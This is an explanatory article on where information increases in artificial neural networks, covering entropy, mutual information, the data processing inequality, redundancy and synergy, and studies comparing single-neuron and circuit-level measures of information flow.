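# Where information flow increases in neural networks: single neurons or circuits

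## What it means for information to flow and to increase

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many elements called neurons, or units. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve or threshold. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and every later layer receives the activations of the layer before it. The last layer gives the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers.

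Training is the search for good weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers have nothing to do with what the input shows. A training algorithm then runs the network on many examples, compares each answer with the right one and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough passes through all the examples, called epochs, a network that began by guessing can read handwritten digits almost without mistakes. Its answers now contain information about the digit that they lacked before. Where in the network this gain lies depends a good deal on how one defines "information" and "increase".

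What it means for information to increase also depends on which parts of the network one looks at. The smallest candidate is a single neuron, and a larger one is a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computations, whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is thus a set of units and connections that together carry out some behaviour. A pathway is a single chain of connections along which a signal can travel from input to output, and one circuit may contain several. In transformers, the design behind current language models, the members of a circuit are often attention heads, which move information from some word positions to others.

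### Entropy and mutual information

The standard measure of information comes from telegraphy and telephony. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set the meaning of messages aside and asked only how uncertain a receiver is about which of the possible messages the sender chose. The measure of that uncertainty is entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over every value x that X can take, and p(x) is the probability of that value. Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. With n possible outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, when it equals log₂ n. For ten equally common digits, that is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

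Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning something else:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when Y is known. In Shannon's example, a line carries binary symbols and gets 1 in 100 of them wrong. The formula gives 0.919 bits per symbol, rather than 0.99, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If the line is so noisy that only half the symbols arrive correctly, by chance alone, the formula gives 0, because the receiver could do just as well by flipping a coin. Counting the correct symbols would still give half a bit per symbol.

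*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies this to an image classifier. The input variable is the digit in the image, which has ten possible values, and the output variable is the digit the network predicts. With random weights, the network's predictions are distributed in much the same way for every digit, so it transmits close to 0 bits about the digit. Suppose the ten digits are equally common. A perfect classifier then transmits all 3.32 bits. A network that is 90% accurate, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine digits, transmits 2.54 bits, nearly a quarter less.

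Accuracy and information can differ much more than that. Suppose a network labels every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, and swaps the other digits in fixed pairs too. It is always wrong, yet it transmits the full 3.32 bits because anyone who knows the swaps can undo them. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to recover the right answer from the output, which usable information is meant to take into account.

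The amount of information also depends on what the information is about. An untrained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its answer may carry up to 3.32 bits about which image it received but almost none about which digit the image shows. For a classifier, the natural variable is the label, the correct answer for each image.

### Capacity is not the amount transmitted

Shannon defined channel capacity as the largest mutual information that a channel can achieve, over all choices of how often each input occurs:

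C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)]

A channel's capacity depends only on the channel, but the information it transmits also depends on the input. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols, which can carry five bits per symbol, but whether it does depends on the source. Similarly, a perfect digit classifier has a capacity of 3.32 bits per image. If half the images are zeros and the other nine digits are equally common, the same classifier, with the same weights, transmits only 2.58 bits per image.

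Counting states gives a cruder upper limit. Shannon observes that a device with two stable positions can store one bit, and N such devices can store N bits. A neuron that is only ever on or off can therefore carry at most 1 bit about anything. Distinguishing ten digits takes at least four such neurons, because three have only eight joint states. Training doesn't change this limit, but it raises the capacity of the channel from digit to answer from near 0 in the untrained classifier, whatever the mix of digits, to near 3.32 bits in a good one. A neuron that can carry a whole bit may carry far less, or may carry a bit about something irrelevant to the task.

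### Why later layers cannot add information

Along the chain from image to answer, information can be kept or lost but never gained. The theorem behind this is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, which one writes as X → Y → Z, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof is short. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* derives it by splitting the information that Y and Z together hold about X in two ways:

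I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. In a chain this term is zero, because Z has no source of information about X other than Y. This leaves I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), and since the last term cannot be negative, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

When two of Shannon's 1% lines are connected end to end, the first delivers 0.919 bits per symbol. After the second, 1.98% of the symbols are wrong and 0.860 bits remain. Information is lost in the same way if one layer of the digit classifier responds identically to every 4 and every 9 but keeps the other digits apart. One bit of uncertainty remains for the two images in ten that show a 4 or a 9, so the layer holds 3.32 − 0.2 = 3.12 bits about the label. Training the later layers cannot recover the missing 0.2 bits. *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through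 Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which a layer responds to all inputs in the same way. That layer has zero entropy, and the network's output carries no information about the input or the label.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, wrote the inequality out for a whole network. With X for the input, Y for the label, T₁ to Tₖ for the hidden layers and Ŷ for the answer, it reads:

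I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Tₖ;Y) ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

The inequality does not rule out a gain from training. It compares the layers of a single network with fixed weights, whereas training changes the weights and can stop a layer from discarding information that the previous layer held.

### Three senses of "increase"

Information may increase over training as the weights improve, over depth from one layer to the next, or over group size from a single neuron to many. In the same network, it can increase in one of these ways but not in another.

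Over training, information about the label can rise steeply, mostly in the layers near the output. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 small networks, each from different random weights, on a yes/no question about 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs. The input held about 0.99 bits of information about the label. They estimated the information in the hidden layers by sorting each neuron's activation into 30 bins and counting. Before training, label information dropped sharply from the early layers to the deep ones. The deep layers gained it over the first few hundred epochs, and in networks with six hidden layers the output reached the full amount within 400 epochs. The early layers had little to gain, since even random weights preserve most of the information there. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still describe early training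 this way.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also reported that layers lose information about the input later in training. Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, lists the main objections to this finding: the decrease may depend on the activation function, it does not appear consistently, and it may be an artefact of how the information is estimated. These objections apply only to the later decrease, not to the early rise in information about the labels.

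The size of the measured rise depends on the width of the network. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports exact values for a digit classifier with very narrow hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. Information rose clearly over 3,000 epochs in the last three hidden layers and the output. In networks without such a bottleneck, the measured information stayed at its maximum throughout training, probably because a wide layer, even with random weights, gives almost every image its own pattern of activations, from which the label can in principle be looked up. Yet *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) shows label information still rising after hundreds of epochs in VGG16 and ResNet10, two much larger image classifiers. These results are hard to reconcile unless the estimates for the larger networks also depend on how cleanly the activations separate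 the classes, which exact mutual information does not.

For whole layers, information never increases with depth. *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) adds that it probably falls at each layer, since one usually cannot recover a layer's input from its output. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat each layer as a single variable, so the value they measure for a layer doesn't depend on how the information is spread among its neurons. The theorem allows one neuron in the fifth layer to carry more information about the label than any single neuron in the fourth, because the later neuron draws on the whole fourth layer. In a transformer, a single word position can likewise gain information about the text from one layer to the next, because attention heads bring it in from other positions, although the activations at all positions taken together cannot.

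Measuring how information changes with group size means comparing single-unit information, the mutual information between one neuron's activation and the label, with joint information, the same quantity for a group of neurons. Adding a neuron to a group never lowers the joint information, but it may add nothing. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) gives an example with three visual neurons that each respond or stay silent when one of four equally likely pictures appears. Identifying the picture takes 2 bits, and each neuron alone provides 1. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to the same two pictures, so together they still provide only 1 bit. Neuron 3 responds to one of those pictures and one other, so neurons 1 and 3 together provide 2 bits. All three together also provide 2 bits, although their single-unit information adds up to 3.

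### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Joint information on its own does not show how a group divides up what it carries. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way of splitting it. Redundant information is available from each of several sources separately. Unique information is available from only one of them, and synergistic information only from several taken together. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, write R for the redundant part, U₁ and U₂ for the unique parts and S for the synergistic part. As Wibral and colleagues set it out, these must satisfy:

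I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Ordinary information theory supplies the left-hand sides of these equations. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this leaves three equations with four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to define one of the four terms separately, and rival formulas for redundancy give different definitions. In a few simple cases the choice makes no difference, because the terms cannot be negative and only one solution meets that requirement.

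In this example, the two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are independent fair coins, each 0 or 1. In the first case, the target Y is a copy of X₁. X₁ determines Y, so I(X₁;Y) = 1 bit. X₂ is independent of Y, so I(X₂;Y) = 0, and R and U₂ must both be 0. The first equation then gives U₁ = 1, which means the whole bit is unique to X₁. The joint information is also 1 bit, so S = 0.

Now let the target be the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. If X₁ is 1, the target is 0 when X₂ is 1 and 1 when X₂ is 0. These are equally likely, so knowing that X₁ is 1 leaves one bit of uncertainty about the target. The same holds if X₁ is 0 and, by symmetry, for X₂. Each input alone gives 0 bits, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all 0. Both inputs together determine the target and give 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

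The table compares these with a third case, in which the two sources are duplicates, like neurons 1 and 2 above, and the target is the value they share. All figures are in bits.

| Target | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (X₁) | 0 |
| XOR of X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared value of duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

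Redundant and synergistic information respond differently to damage. Removing one of the duplicates leaves the bit intact, but removing either input to the XOR destroys it. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a trade-off in which redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy makes it efficient but fragile.

XOR is also a convenient small example of the whole question, because a network can compute it with two hidden neurons. One hidden neuron is on if at least one input is 1 (OR), and the other is on only if both inputs are 1 (AND). The output neuron is on when the first is on and the second is off. Here is how much information each stage carries about the XOR of the inputs, in bits.

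| Stage | Best single neuron | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden layer (OR, AND) | 0.31 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |

Information about the XOR does not increase with depth for whole layers, because the inputs already contain the full bit and later layers preserve it. For single neurons, it rises from 0 to 0.31 to 1 bit. As group size grows, the second input adds the entire bit, while the output layer has only one neuron, so grouping adds nothing there. Over training, the output neuron may go from 0 bits to 1 if, for example, poor starting weights make it copy X₁, which carries no information about the XOR. So even in this tiny network, one can attribute the gain to the output neuron, to the combination of signals that feeds it, or to the conversion of a bit that was present from the start into one that a single neuron carries.

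There are three views of how training changes the information in a network. On the single-neuron view, training makes individual neurons carry more information on their own. On the circuit view, it makes several units together carry more information that none of them carries alone. On the third view, the amount of information in the network hardly needs to change, because the early layers already held it, and training puts it into a form that a simple decoder can read.

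## The view that single neurons come to carry more information

A digit classifier usually has one output neuron per digit, and with training each becomes a fairly reliable sign of whether the image contains its digit. A neuron that is on for its own digit and off for the other nine carries 0.47 bits about the label. If neurons in the middle of the network also come to carry more information individually, the network's gain might be little more than the sum of many small gains in single neurons. None of the researchers whose work bears on this view claims that single neurons account for the whole gain, so support for the view has to come from the theory of noisy channels and from measurements of single units in trained networks.

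### A neuron as a noisy channel

An activation is a number, and a number with endless decimals could in principle carry unlimited information. In practice, noise limits it. Suppose the activation is the sum of a signal and some random noise, both following the bell-shaped normal distribution. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, and the activation carries this many bits about the signal:

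I = ½ log₂(1 + SNR)

No other distribution carries more information for a signal of the same strength, so this is also the channel's capacity. A neuron with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 can carry ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. Raising the ratio to 255 doubles this to ½ log₂ 256 = 4 bits.

Adding a second neuron with a ratio of 15 also gives 4 bits in total, provided its signal and noise are independent of the first neuron's. If it carries the same signal with independent noise, averaging the two only doubles the ratio to 30, and the pair carries 2.48 bits. Improving a single neuron avoids this overlap, but the required ratio rises steeply. Going from 4 bits to 8 would take a ratio of 65,535.

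Most artificial neurons have no noise in the ordinary sense, because the same input always produces the same activation. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) therefore count any part of the activation that isn't useful for the task as noise. The more accurately a neuron computes a useful quantity, the higher its signal-to-noise ratio.

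### Better neurons or more neurons

Spieler and colleagues built networks from neurons much more elaborate than the usual kind. Each one has several memory units that fade at different speeds and a small internal network that updates them, though it still outputs a single number. More memory units make a neuron more capable, but they also use up parameters. With a fixed budget of P parameters, the number of neurons is

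N = P / (kₑ + k_c)

where kₑ is the number of parameters inside each neuron and k_c the number of weights on its incoming connections. The information in the whole layer is then

I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + s · i^(−β))

The sum over i covers the N independent components of the layer's activity. The strongest component has a signal-to-noise ratio of s, which grows with kₑ up to a ceiling. The exponent β describes how much the neurons overlap. If β is 0, all components are equally strong, so a second neuron doubles the information. If β is above 0, each component is weaker than the one before, so each extra neuron adds less information than the last.

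The experiments used two tasks, adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. Using more neurons or more complex neurons improved performance on both. With a fixed budget, the best networks had a moderate number of moderately complex neurons. On the Wikipedia task, quadrupling the budget raised both the best number of neurons, from 512 to 1,024, and the best number of memory units in each, from 15 to 25.

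The formula predicts these trade-offs well. With its parameters measured separately, its predictions for other budgets correlated at 0.98 with actual performance. But the measured values limit how informative a neuron can be. The ratio s levels off at about 1.4, so even the strongest component carries no more than 0.62 bits. Raising s from 1 to that level takes roughly 90 times as many parameters per neuron. Adding neurons also helps little, because β is about 1.17. According to the formula, doubling the internal parameters of every neuron adds roughly 5% to the layer's information, and so does doubling the number of neurons from 512 to 1,024.

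In small transformers, by contrast, the best size for an attention head stayed at about 16 dimensions as the budget grew, so a larger budget was best used to add heads. The comparison is also between finished networks of different designs, so it doesn't show where information increases while a network is training. Spieler and colleagues did observe that the neurons' activations became less correlated with one another during training, which is an improvement in the group.

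In *Does a larger neural network mean greater information transmission efficiency?*, Paprocki, Pregowska and Szczepanski (2022) calculated how information transmission changes when neurons are added without training. Their model neurons either fire or stay silent, and all receive the same five on-off inputs through unreliable synapses. For each network size, they used the input rate and synapse reliability that let the most information through.

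| Neurons | Most information transmitted (bits) | Average per neuron (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.203 | 0.241 |
| 10 | 1.304 | 0.130 |
| 30 | 1.597 | 0.053 |
| 60 | 1.797 | 0.030 |

Using twelve times as many neurons increases the information transmitted by only about half. The lack of training explains much of this small gain, so the result is only weak support for improving neurons rather than adding more. Every neuron treats the five inputs alike, so its response depends only on how many are active, not which ones. That number has an entropy of at most 2.2 bits, so no quantity of these neurons can transmit more. The paper's extrapolation of 2.57 bits for 10,000 neurons exceeds this limit. Training could give each neuron different weights. With reliable synapses, five neurons that each copied a different input would transmit all 5 bits.

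### Information per unit in VGG-16 and the rat brain

The best evidence for the single-neuron view comes from measuring units directly, in networks with and without training. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) did this for VGG-16, an image classifier whose early units each respond to a small patch of the image. They compared a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with one that had random weights. They showed both versions 1,500 photographs, sampled 250 units from each layer and estimated the mutual information between each unit's activation and various properties of the patch it responds to. They then divided each estimate by the entropy of the property to make the results comparable.

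| Property | Information per unit, from early to late layers of the trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Falls throughout | Much higher in the first layer, then falls gradually |
| Contrast | Peaks in the third convolutional layer, then falls sharply | Lower in early layers, higher in late ones |
| Direction of the main edge | Peaks in the fifth convolutional layer, then falls sharply | No such peak |
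| Corners | Peaks in the fifth convolutional layer, then falls more gradually | No such peak |
| Category of the image | Low for about half the layers, then rises, most steeply in the last few | No trend |

The evidence supports the single-neuron view well for image category, which the network has to output. Training raised the information that individual late units carry about category, and in the second half of the convolutional layers, the accuracy of a simple decoder reading a sample of units rose along with that information. The absolute amounts of information are less certain because ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 1,500 photographs may include only one or two of each. Estimates from so few examples are prone to error even after the correction that Muratore and colleagues applied. The comparison with the untrained network is more trustworthy, since both networks went through the same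 procedure.

Earlier recordings from four visual areas of the rat brain show a similar pattern. From the first area to the last, single neurons carried less information about brightness and contrast and more about which object was in view. In both systems, single neurons come to carry more information about some variables but not others.

To test whether training causes the losses, Muratore and colleagues also built hybrids of VGG-16, with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. Units in the later layers of these hybrids kept more information about brightness than those in the fully trained network. Information about contrast even grew through the random convolutional layers and dropped only near the end. So the later layers of the trained network discard contrast because of their training rather than their depth. The hybrids also complicate the single-neuron view,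 because information per unit rose from layer to layer among units whose weights had never been trained.

### Whether the informative neurons are the important ones

A neuron may carry information that the rest of the network never uses. Researchers usually check this by ablation, which means switching neurons off. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, combined ablation with measurements of single-unit information. They trained many small networks to classify digits, items of clothing or colour photographs. For each neuron, they recorded only whether it was on or off and computed how much information this gave about the class. Single-unit information was higher in deeper layers of the networks for digits and clothing, but increased only slightly in the network for photographs. They then ranked the neurons and switched them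 off one by one, starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

Across a whole network, ranking neurons by information was a poor guide to which ones could be removed. In networks trained on digits, switching off the least informative neurons first did more damage than switching off neurons at random, and the damage was severe in networks trained with dropout, a method that turns off random neurons at each training step. The least informative neurons were mostly in the first hidden layer, where each neuron detects a general feature that carries little information about the digit by itself. The more informative neurons in the second layer depend on those features, so losing them also disrupts the later layers.

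Within a single layer, the ranking generally worked. Removing the most informative neurons hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing the least informative hurt it less. This pattern did not hold when the layers were pooled, which is a case of Simpson's paradox. Within layers, the pattern was clear for ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass on positive values unchanged. It was weak for neurons with an S-shaped response and for networks that rescale their activations during training.

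Two layers of the photograph network had similar measurements but depended on their neurons in different ways. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth hidden layer, 100 of the informative neurons were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed to destroy it, so many of the informative neurons were dispensable.

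Amjad and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. The joint information of a layer cannot increase with depth, so if each neuron in a deeper layer carries more, the neurons probably share much of it. *Shannon observables* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that redundancy about the label rises sharply in the first epoch of training. *Higher-Order Mutual Information Reveals Synergistic Sub-Networks for Multi-Neuron Importance* used a different measure and found the opposite pattern across layers, with redundancy dominating the first layer and synergy the last. Where the redundancy account holds, part of the gain per neuron is information that other neurons also carry, which adds nothing to the layer's joint information. In the final version of their study, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, Amjad, Liu and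 Geiger conclude that single-neuron measures are "not sufficient to characterize the behavior" of a network.

### Bits per neuron

Another way to get impressive figures for single neurons is to divide a network's total by the number of neurons. Cai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Spiking Neural Networks Using a Single Neuron with Autapses*, worked with spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. They replaced a whole layer with one neuron that feeds its own past pulses back to itself after various delays. This neuron does the layer's work in sequence, over many internal time steps. They calculated its information content as

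S = accuracy × number of images × log₂(number of classes) / number of neurons

On handwritten digits, an ordinary layer of 64 neurons scored 3,113.89 bits per neuron and the single neuron scored 199,237.63. The layer's total was 199,289 bits, so the total fell very slightly with the single neuron. Cai and colleagues attribute the rise in bits per neuron mainly to the lower neuron count. An epoch of training took 91 seconds with the single neuron and 8 seconds with the layer.

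The formula doesn't measure mutual information either. A network that guesses at random among ten digits is right a tenth of the time, so the formula gives it 0.33 bits per image, although its guesses carry no information. The experiment does show that one physical neuron can replace many if it has enough time, and that a count of neurons is a weak basis for deciding where information lies. Even here, training adjusted the neuron's connections to itself, among other things.

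### Gains that come from a neuron's connections

The main objection to the single-neuron view is that a neuron's gain in information may come from the connections that feed it. Suppose 17 neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, so that each carries 2 bits. A neuron in the next layer that averages all 17 keeps the signal and cancels most of the noise. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 17 × 15 = 255, so it carries 4 bits. Before training, its random weights might have added up to zero, which would have cancelled the signal and left the neuron with no information about it.

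A measurement of that last neuron would show its information rising from 0 to 4 bits, as the single-neuron view predicts. But the 17 earlier neurons together already held those 4 bits, and only the weights linking them to the last one changed. An increase can therefore be measured in one neuron even if training produced it elsewhere.

Training can also reduce the information a neuron carries, as in the first layer of VGG-16, where units lose information about brightness. Muratore and colleagues attribute this loss to the incoming weights. Each unit combines a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. Random weights on so few pixels often have mostly the same sign, so the unit's activation follows the overall brightness. Training balances the positive and negative weights, so uniform brightness cancels out and the unit responds to differences within the patch.

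*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) reports a related finding in a spiking network trained to recognise 100 kinds of object. For each neuron, the researchers identified the group of neurons in the previous layer whose pulses correlated with its own. The neuron reliably encoded the image's class only when many members of that group fired together, which was rare. Shuffling the network's weights broke up these groups. The researchers have not yet tested the groups by ablation, so they have shown only a correlation between a group's activity and its neuron's information.

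A defender of the single-neuron view can reply that a neuron's incoming weights are part of the neuron. Each weight in a simple layered network feeds exactly one neuron, and without its weights a neuron is only a fixed curve with a threshold. If one accepts this, most of the objection is about what to count as part of a neuron. One can also count neurons and connections separately, since even a single weighted connection can count as a channel. Spieler and colleagues count parameters this way, and in their model extra connections help mainly by letting neurons learn different signals, which lowers β.

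A cleaner test is to train only what clearly belongs to the neuron. Each neuron has a bias, a constant added to its weighted inputs that in effect sets its threshold. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) proves that networks with fixed random weights and learned biases can, with high probability, approximate arbitrary functions. A network can therefore learn a task without changing the weight of any connection, which is probably the strongest single result in favour of the single-neuron view. However, ordinary training also changes the weights, and a low enough bias silences its neuron and every pathway through it. The same paper points out that learned biases can reproduce any solution found by masking parts of a random network. Training the biases alone may therefore amount to selecting a circuit from existing connections.

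## The view that circuits carry what no single neuron does

Information can pass through a layer in which no single unit carries any of it. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020) gives a simple example. Unit A holds a message M, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Unit C flips a fair coin and sends the result, Z (0 or 1), to A. A then sends M XOR Z to a receiver, B, while C sends Z to B. B recovers M in full by comparing the two signals, which are equal if M is 0 and differ if M is 1.

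Z is independent of M, and M XOR Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever M is, so each connection alone carries 0 bits about M. Together they carry 1 bit, all of it synergistic. Cryptographers use the same method to hide messages from eavesdroppers. Someone who measured the signals one at a time would find 1 bit at A, 0 bits on each connection to B, and 1 bit again at B. By the data processing inequality, B can't have created that bit, so the two signals must have carried it together.

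### A gain in training that no single neuron shows

The small XOR network with two hidden neurons shows how training, which the masked message doesn't involve, could produce a gain of this kind. Suppose both hidden neurons initially compute OR. Each carries 0.31 bits about the XOR of the inputs, and because they are duplicates, the pair also carries 0.31 bits. Training then raises one neuron's threshold until it computes AND, turning on only when both inputs are 1. AND also carries 0.31 bits, so neither neuron carries more than before, but the pair now determines the XOR and therefore carries the full bit.

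The two single-unit values add up to only 0.62 bits, so at least 0.38 bits of the pair's information must be synergistic. Although the gain could be credited to the one neuron whose bias changed in training, measuring that neuron alone would give 0.31 bits both before and after. The neuron that averages 17 others is the opposite case, because measuring it alone shows a gain that comes from its connections.

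### Defining which connections carry a message

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover wanted to trace a message M, such as what a person is looking at, through the brain. In their model, units send one another signals in discrete time steps. A layered network fits this model if each layer counts as one step. They wanted to define when a connection carries information about M. Their one requirement was that if no connection carries this information at some step, none carries it at any later step. They call this the Broken Telephone property.

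In the masked message example, B's output depends on M, but each signal X entering B, taken alone, has I(M;X) = 0. The obvious definition, that a connection carries information about M if I(M;X) > 0 for its signal X, would therefore exclude every connection into B.

A natural repair is to also count a connection if its signal becomes informative about M when combined with the signal on one other connection. M XOR Z passes this test, because M can be computed from it and Z. But the test fails if A masks the message with two coins instead of one. Three connections then carry M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂, Z₁, and Z₂. Any two of these signals together give no information about M, so no connection counts, even though B recovers M from all three.

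Conditioning on every other connection at once doesn't work either. Suppose that M XOR Z travels to B along two routes, and that C keeps a copy of Z in its memory, which the model treats as a connection from C to itself. Each signal now has a duplicate, so it adds nothing about M once all the others are known, and again no connection counts as carrying information about M.

The definition that Venkatesh and colleagues settled on requires only that some suitable subset exists. A connection with signal X carries information about M if

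I(M; X | S) > 0 for at least one subset S of the other signals at that step

The subset may be empty, which covers signals that are informative on their own. With the duplicated signals, the right subset for M XOR Z contains a copy of Z but not the other copy of M XOR Z. The paper also proves that a connection meets this definition exactly when it carries information alone or has synergistic information with some group of other connections.

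It seems odd that the connection from C to B counts as carrying information about M, since C only flipped a coin and never received the message. Venkatesh and colleagues call C an orphan, a unit that sends out information about M without taking any in. They defend this by arguing that Z and M XOR Z are statistically interchangeable. Each is a fair coin independent of M, and the two together determine M, so no measure based only on the observed signals could count one and not the other. Orphans also mean that this kind of flow isn't conserved, unlike the flow of water through pipes.

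### The guarantee of a path and the cost of finding it

If a unit's output depends on M, the definition guarantees at least one path to it from the units where M entered, with every connection on the path carrying information about M. Because of orphans, one can't prove this by applying the data processing inequality to one unit after another, so Venkatesh and colleagues use a proof by contradiction. If no such path existed, one could draw a line between the input units and the output unit so that no connection crossing it carried information about M. The first units beyond the line receive signals only from across it, so their outputs would be independent of M. The next units receive signals from across the line and from those first units, so their outputs would also be independent of M. Repeating this argument up to the output unit would make its output independent of M, which contradicts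 the assumption that it depends on M.

The guarantee holds only if one observes every connection. If Z reaches B through a unit that nobody recorded, M XOR Z looks like noise and the path goes undetected. A study that records only some of a layer's neurons can therefore miss information that the whole layer carries.

Finding the right subset also takes a lot of computation. A system of N units, each connected to all the others and to itself, has N² connections and 2^(N²) subsets of those connections. Six units give about 69 billion subsets, and Venkatesh and colleagues put the practical limit at around five or six units. With so many tests, some will also come out positive by chance. Sparse wiring makes the search easier. For example, the brain's reward network has 11 regions in one standard account but only 17 of the 121 possible connections, which leaves 131,072 subsets.

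### Pruning connections according to what they carry

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether their measure could predict what happens when one removes a connection. In an artificial network, all the outgoing connections of a neuron carry the same activation, so they measured flow for neurons first. For a neuron V with activation X, they took the largest value over all subsets S of activations in the same layer:

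F(V) = max I(M; X | S)

They then multiplied F(V) by the absolute value of a connection's weight to get the flow on that connection, a step they describe as heuristic. Searching over neurons takes less computation than searching over connections. For each neuron, the search tries every subset of the other neurons in its layer, which is only four subsets in a layer of three neurons but would be 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, in a layer of 100.

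The networks learned from biased data, and the researchers tracked two messages in each. One was the correct label. The other was a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, which the output should not reveal. They measured bias by how accurately one could guess the attribute from the network's answer. There were four kinds of network:

- A network with three hidden neurons learned from synthetic data in which two of the three inputs were biased.
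- Another network of the same size predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had skewed the data so that two-thirds of the men had high incomes and two-thirds of the women had low ones.
- A larger network for the census data had two hidden layers of three neurons.
- The largest had five hidden layers of six neurons and separated images of 4s and 9s from images of 5s and 8s. The attribute was whether the digit was odd or even.

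For each kind, the researchers trained 100 networks, each starting from different random weights. To estimate how much information the activations carried about the message, they usually trained a separate classifier to guess the message from the activations. If the message is equally likely to be yes or no and the classifier is right 90% of the time, the activations must carry at least 0.53 bits about it.

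In one experiment, the researchers removed connections one at a time and recorded how far accuracy and bias fell. The table shows the correlation between a connection's flow and the size of the fall for the earliest and latest sets of connections they analysed. A value of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Network | Label flow and fall in accuracy, earliest | Same, latest | Attribute flow and fall in bias, earliest | Same, latest |
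|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Census, smaller | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Census, larger | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Digits | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

Information flow predicted the effect of removing a connection fairly well early in the small networks but hardly at all just before the output. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the weak results near the output to redundancy, since the two output neurons give the same answer in mirror image and removing a connection to one leaves the other intact. They suggest that in the digit networks, a single connection is too small a part of the whole to matter much.

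Another experiment gradually weakened the neurons or connections with the most attribute flow relative to label flow. On the synthetic data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by only 2. Weakening those with the most label flow relative to attribute flow increased bias, while accuracy held steady for a while and then fell. In the smaller census network, weakening random targets gave results between these two. On the census data, weakening whole neurons worked better than weakening individual connections.

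These results show that information flow can help locate the parts of a small network that matter for a given message. They are weaker evidence for the circuit view. The measure includes synergy, but the researchers did not compare it with plain single-unit information, which might have picked out the same targets. For the digit networks, they also used a faster estimate based only on correlations. M, Z and M XOR Z are uncorrelated with one another, so this estimate would give 0 bits for the masked message, even for both signals together. Every network in the study was already trained, so the results don't show whether training increased the flow.

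Venkatesh and colleagues also point out that the amount of information about M flowing through a neuron does not determine the neuron's effect on the output. A neuron may carry a great deal of information about M but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. Conversely, a neuron with no information about M may act as a gate, letting the next neuron respond to M at one value and keeping it silent at another. Removing the gate changes how the output depends on M. A circuit can therefore include neurons that are essential to transmitting a message but carry no information about it, alone or in combination.

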